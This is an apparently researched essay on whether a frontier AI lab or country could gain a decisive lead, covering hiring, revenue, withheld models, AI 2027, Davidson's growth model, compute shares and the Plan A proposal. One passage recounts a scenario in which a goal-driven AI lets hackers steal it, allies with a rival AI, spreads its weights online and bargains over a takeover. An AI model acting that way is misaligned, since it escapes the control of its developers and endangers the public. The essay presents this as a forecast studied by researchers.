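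Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April 2025, a level OpenAI had passed almost seven months earlier. That summer Meta set up a new laboratory and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some of them for very large sums. Its next major model, Muse Spark, scored 155 in April 2026, which put Meta about four months behind on Epoch's figures. Meta had therefore narrowed the gap within a year of hiring the researchers, but it was also spending heavily on computing power, so the hiring doesn't explain all of the improvement.

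Outright theft has had less visible effect. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023 while working on plans for a company in China. American prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The files concerned Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in data centres, and no frontier model is known to have come from them. Successful thefts may stay hidden, so court records are a poor guide to how many there have been.

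### Paying for the lead

Claim 4 relied on patient backers to support a project while it hoarded its ideas. The leaders have instead sold access to their models, which has been very lucrative. In late November 2026, the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and expected OpenAI's to reach about $70 billion. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists it at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model produces. Anthropic keeps the weights and the training methods to itself. This arrangement is very close to what Wei Dai described in 2019.

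Kokotajlo was nevertheless right that investors would be patient. Anthropic went public in November in what Parekh calls the biggest share offering ever, and investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at about $1.2 trillion each. Investors have needed to be patient because Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing power and OpenAI about $750 billion. Each sum is roughly eleven years of revenue at the current rate, so both companies are counting on rapid growth or much more outside money.

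These figures support Christiano's objection that a hoarder would fall behind in funding. A company in Anthropic's position that stopped selling would have to find $81 billion a year elsewhere, less whatever it saved by no longer serving customers. A single backer could cover losses like DeepMind's in 2019, but only a few governments and the largest companies could cover this much. The company's main rival would still have its own revenue to spend.

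One company did plan to operate as the essay imagined. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and it raised a billion dollars within three months. But it was a newcomer when it began keeping its work private, and it did not have a year's lead to protect.

### Models and discoveries kept back

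The main limit of all these measurements is that they compare only released models. A company's internal models may put it much further ahead, or further behind, than public scores show.

The history of o3 suggests how far release dates can misstate a company's lead. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. In between, Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch's index with a score of 144, below o3's 147. By release dates, Google DeepMind was ahead for three weeks. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, OpenAI had already been showing results from a stronger model for three months, though the version it released may have differed from the one it announced. Google DeepMind may also have had a better model that it had not released.

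Companies sometimes reveal what they are holding back. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published internal measurements of log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Reading the values off OpenAI's chart, Parekh puts GPT-6 Astra at about 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra at about 0.76 and an unreleased model near 0.73. The step from the best model on sale to the internal one was therefore larger than the step between OpenAI's last two major releases. Because each company measures perplexity on its own data, the figures can't show whether OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic.

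Pachocki acknowledged that publication would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Kokotajlo replied by thanking OpenAI and adding that this was more than Anthropic had shared (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

A company can also use a model before releasing it to the public. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it to find and fix them. In June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the record before Mythos. Anthropic's partners used their early access for defence, but an attacker with the same access would have had many vulnerabilities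 to exploit that nobody else knew about.

The clearest example of hoarded ideas became public on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. Both companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Still, a secret way to break widely used encryption could matter in a contest for power much more directly than a few points on an index.

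But two companies had such findings at about the same time, and a hoarded idea adds to a lead only while the rival lacks it. In the previous section's model, a leader that hoards 30% of all new ideas ends up five and a half months ahead if the pace of discovery rises tenfold every three years. If the follower soon finds half of those ideas for itself, the leader's effective share is 15% and its lead falls to about eleven weeks. We can't tell from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, or which was first, so we can't use it to work out what fraction of hoarded ideas a follower really finds.

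The companies don't expect the secret to last. They note in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and both now plan to replace their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now.

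## The argument's return when AI does the research, 2025–2026

In April 2025 Kokotajlo returned to the question with a different premise. He had resigned from OpenAI the year before and now ran the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit. The group's scenario *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are only three to nine months behind. By the 2019 conversion, such a lead matches a 30-year lead in the industrial era only if progress is 40 to 120 times as fast as it was then. In the scenario, the speed comes from OpenBrain's decision to automate AI research before anything else.

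Kokotajlo and his colleagues measure the effect with a multiplier, the number of weeks the company would need without AI's help to match one week of algorithmic progress with it. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 in March 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. By September, 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human are working at about 50 times human speed, and only a shortage of computing power for experiments limits their progress. The multiplier covers algorithms alone, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, so overall progress in June is only about five times as fast as normal.

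This setting removes most of the reason for the 2021 retraction. Leads shrank in Kokotajlo's model because public ideas helped leader and follower alike. When OpenBrain's own AIs make nearly all of its discoveries and the company keeps them to itself, public ideas contribute little. A follower that does the same research with its own AIs six months later stays six months behind however fast the pace becomes, but the faster the pace, the more progress those six months contain. At a steady 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead amounts to 50 years of progress at the normal pace.

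In *AI 2027* the gap is much less than 30 years, because the pace of progress is still rising. A follower six months behind in September 2027 is where OpenBrain was in March, and the multiplier was well below 50 for most of the months between. Those months add up to seven to nine years of ordinary algorithmic progress, depending on how smoothly the pace rose. That is still a large gap for six months, but it is a gap in software.

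The lead is also harder to keep in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. The multiplier rises 12.5-fold between March and September. If the stock of ideas grows at the same rate, a follower six months behind has 8% as many ideas as the leader, so it stays six months behind only if it cannot get more than that by any route. If the leader hoarded 30% of new ideas, the share that Kokotajlo thought in 2021 might be enough, its lead would settle at under four weeks.

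Kokotajlo's team assumed that some secrets would leak. In the scenario, China steals the trained parameters of one OpenBrain model in February 2027 and keeps receiving secrets from a spy until August, when it is two months behind. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that he found such a theft quite plausible. He said AI companies could stop their researchers from talking to other teams and limit who can access the models, but mostly don't because it would slow them down against their rivals.

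### Outgrowing the world

Whoever leads in software still has to turn that lead into power over territory, factories and people. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson considered a way to do this without a war. If the country that leads in AI came to produce nearly all of the world's output, it would have a decisive strategic advantage. He set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

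In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, which keeps their relative sizes fixed. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country can then turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. (Most economists, he notes, do not expect growth to accelerate much.) He models the change with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

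where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* sets how strongly size feeds growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows two countries that start at 2 and 1, with *k* = 0.01 and time in years.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
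| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

The larger economy becomes infinite in year 50, so the equation must stop holding before then. Until it does, the smaller economy follows the same path 50 years later. Its share of total output keeps falling even though its lag stays constant. This is the same as Kokotajlo's analogy of two cars with no wind, applied to output instead of ideas.

Davidson argues that when countries trade freely, their growth depends on the size of their combined economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would go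 from 25% to about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson doubts that the expense would stop a determined leader. If output elsewhere fell just as sharply, the leader would keep its majority of world output, and in an economy that doubles every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

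Davidson takes the copying of technology more seriously. Countries behind the frontier can adopt inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies were competing to make. AI companies would also earn the most by combining their systems with factories and workers, which are mostly abroad, so most of the new machines would be built and run in other countries. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop the spread of technology. He thinks an American-led bloc might make that effort against authoritarian states, or a small group might make it after seizing power in a coup.

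Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". A company would coordinate its own trades better than a country could. But it would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of capital and nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month to pass $400 trillion. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year once AI could do human work in general, and he thought the company would probably fail.

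### Copying at human speed or machine speed

Kokotajlo objected that Davidson had overrated copying, and cited the section on leaks and spies from his 2019 essay. He argued that engineers reverse-engineer foreign products at human speed, so if the country that designed a product is advancing 100 times faster than normal, the copy will be obsolete before it is finished. He also thought spying would nearly stop. Once AIs do the research, no human employee knows the important secrets, and a company can control what its AIs disclose far more easily than it can control an industry full of people.

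This is stronger than the 2019 claim, which was only that leaks would not speed up. It also assumes that the AIs stay under control, which Kokotajlo doubts and which does not happen in *AI 2027*.

Davidson replied that copying is easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues. He saw no reason why AI that speeds up invention a hundredfold should speed up copying by less. He accepted that spying would decline but thought it had always contributed little to catching up, since OpenAI had probably given away more by selling and publicising o1 than any spy had taken.

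Davidson and Kokotajlo turned out to be picturing different scenarios. Davidson assumed that a country such as Germany would have strong AI of its own or could rent it, while Kokotajlo assumed that for some months only one country would have superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best people at everything. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would speed up almost as much as invention if everyone had such systems. Davidson agreed that in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month gap might be too wide for reverse engineering to close. He equated that gap to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly.

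Whether followers can rent the leader's AI depends on whether the leader has a close competitor. Davidson pointed out that two closely matched American companies would both want German customers, including those who used the AI to copy American products. A lone company would have a strong reason to refuse them. Kokotajlo expected it to keep its best system to itself, sell the second best, and make sure nobody used that one to catch up.

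Davidson's other example was ASML, the Dutch firm that is the only maker of the machines for printing the most advanced chips. ASML might demand a large part of the leading AI company's gains, because it could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, hack it, hire away its staff or bid for its suppliers, and build its own machines within those six months. He admitted that ASML was about the best example of a firm with power over an AI company. The historical cases from 2019 don't help settle whether a monopolist can hold out against an opponent cleverer than any that has existed.

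They still disagreed about how fast industry would grow after the intelligence explosion. Davidson thought that if software improvements ran out while the industrial build-up still had years to go, the followers would get equally good AI in time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the two phases to overlap, so that within six months the leader would have more than half of the world's useful capital. Davidson accepted that this would be enough, but he was unsure whether capital would double in under three months so soon after the explosion.

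That threshold matters differently for countries and companies. Suppose the leader's capital doubles every three months for six months while everyone else's stays the same. A country that starts with a quarter of the world's capital ends with 57%. Davidson's company grows from $1 trillion to $4 trillion, about 1% of the total, and would have had to double every three weeks to end up with more than everyone else combined. Davidson later added a note to Forethought's page saying he now thought the company case more plausible, because AI at the end of an intelligence explosion would be far more capable than the AI he had first considered.

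Kokotajlo expects such speed partly because of a historical precedent. He told 80,000 Hours that American car factories had raised aircraft production by orders of magnitude during the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligent managers could go about five times faster than people did. He offered grass as an upper bound, since it doubles every few weeks on sunlight and a little water. Grass is evidence that such doubling times are physically possible, but a robot factory may not be able to reach them. Even in *AI 2027*, the industrial transformation takes a year, which is longer than OpenBrain's initial lead, so a rival nine months behind would have its own superintelligence before the leader had finished.

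### What AI and computing power could do in 2026

All of this depends on AI doing nearly all the research, which it was not yet doing in 2026. In August Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AI was already writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI but had not fully automated their research. The work left to people limits the speed-up. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.33 times as fast. A 50-fold speed-up would require AI to do 98% of the work.

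Choosing what to study may be the hardest part of research to hand over to AI. Kokotajlo's interviewer, Kevin Frazier, cited research by Sayash Kapoor and others which found that AI was not yet very good at producing original research proposals. Kokotajlo answered that AI does not gain this ability in *AI 2027* until mid-2027, so its absence a year earlier "doesn't mean much". That is a fair defence of the forecast, but if the findings are right, a leading company in 2026 still depended on its own researchers and on outside ideas for new directions.

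Kokotajlo expects that to change soon. In July 2026, his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Kokotajlo's 2021 guess also required the leader to be doing 30% of the relevant research by then. Companies don't publish their shares of research, so the table uses computing power as a rough proxy, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. It divides the median figures for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by two possible world totals from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The world total is 16 million if chips start work three months after their sale, and 12 million if they take six.

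| Company | Millions of H100 equivalents | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 4% | 5% |

None of the five companies had close to 30% of the world's AI computing power. Even the top of Epoch's range for Google DeepMind, about 2.5 million, gives at most 21%. But much of the world's AI hardware is used to recommend videos or serve advertisements, and OpenAI's share rises to 28% if only these five companies are counted as doing relevant research. Google as a whole owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and could have given its AI laboratory far more of it. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, whereas *AI 2027*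 put China's share at about 12% in mid-2026.

OpenAI's share of the world's computing power also grew in 2025, as its computing power quadrupled while the world's tripled. If both rates continued, OpenAI alone would pass 30% of the world total between mid-2028 and mid-2029, close to Kokotajlo's date for full automation. Epoch AI doubts that the largest companies can keep growing this fast for long once they have absorbed most of the supply, unless AI speeds up the economy.

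Computing power is an imperfect measure of research capacity. About half of OpenAI's computing power went to serving customers in 2025, and more hardware brings less than proportional gains in research speed. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times the computing power might make research three times as fast. By that rule, a company with twice its rival's hardware would do research only about 40% faster.

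### Rival AIs and a plan to spread the frontier

By early 2026 the assumption of one dominant company looked doubtful even to Kokotajlo's own group. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld reran the scenario with two American rivals one month behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain pulls ahead, its two rivals merge to keep up, and the government then forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to the merged company. The United States still ends up with a single leading project, but it is the merged company rather than OpenBrain.

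That project still can't dictate terms. OpenBrain's most advanced AI, which has goals of its own, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, allies itself with China's leading AI and then spreads its own weights across the internet. Veld puts the two AIs' chance of taking over the world at that stage at about 10% and falling, because the Americans have far more computing power. The AIs settle for a bargain that leaves people and the American AI with a quarter of outer space. Their alliance resembles the danger that Kokotajlo had come to think most plausible by 2021, in which AIs from different projects join forces. In a comment on the scenario, he found the settlement a bit too fast and too optimistic, and thought the United States might instead have kept racing and "won everything".

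Veld thinks a narrow race gives companies less time for safety but also pushes them to sell powerful models early, so the public and the government learn what AI can do before one company has too much power.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a proposal to slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private.

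Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that slower, open research would let other companies and countries catch up without any further measures. In his 2021 model, they would catch up mostly because the research is open. A leader that hoards a fixed share of new ideas keeps the same proportional advantage however fast research moves, so a slowdown alone would not reduce its lead in ideas.

His reason for wanting this is a version of the 2019 conclusion. He told Lawfare that automating AI research as fast as possible would be a "power grab" even if a company's AIs obeyed it perfectly. The company's competitors would probably be a few months behind and have much weaker AI, and its chief executive might be able to control the American government from behind the scenes. Having several leading companies in one country would not be enough protection, since the government could nationalise them all. Plan A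 therefore calls for frontier companies in several countries.

One reader of the announcement objected that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would more likely seize the AI companies than leave them in private hands. That would create the concentrated control that Plan A is supposed to prevent. Publishing the research would make abuse easier to detect but would not by itself take the computers away from whoever held them.

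The agreement could also make a later race faster. After a few years the world might have 100 times as much computing power. If the deal then collapsed, this would speed up research about tenfold by Kokotajlo's rule. He and his colleagues propose kill switches that would let either government destroy the data centres built since the agreement. A cruder alternative is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and for China to build its new ones in Canada, where the other side could easily capture them. The team's estimates of the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it range from 5% to 20%.
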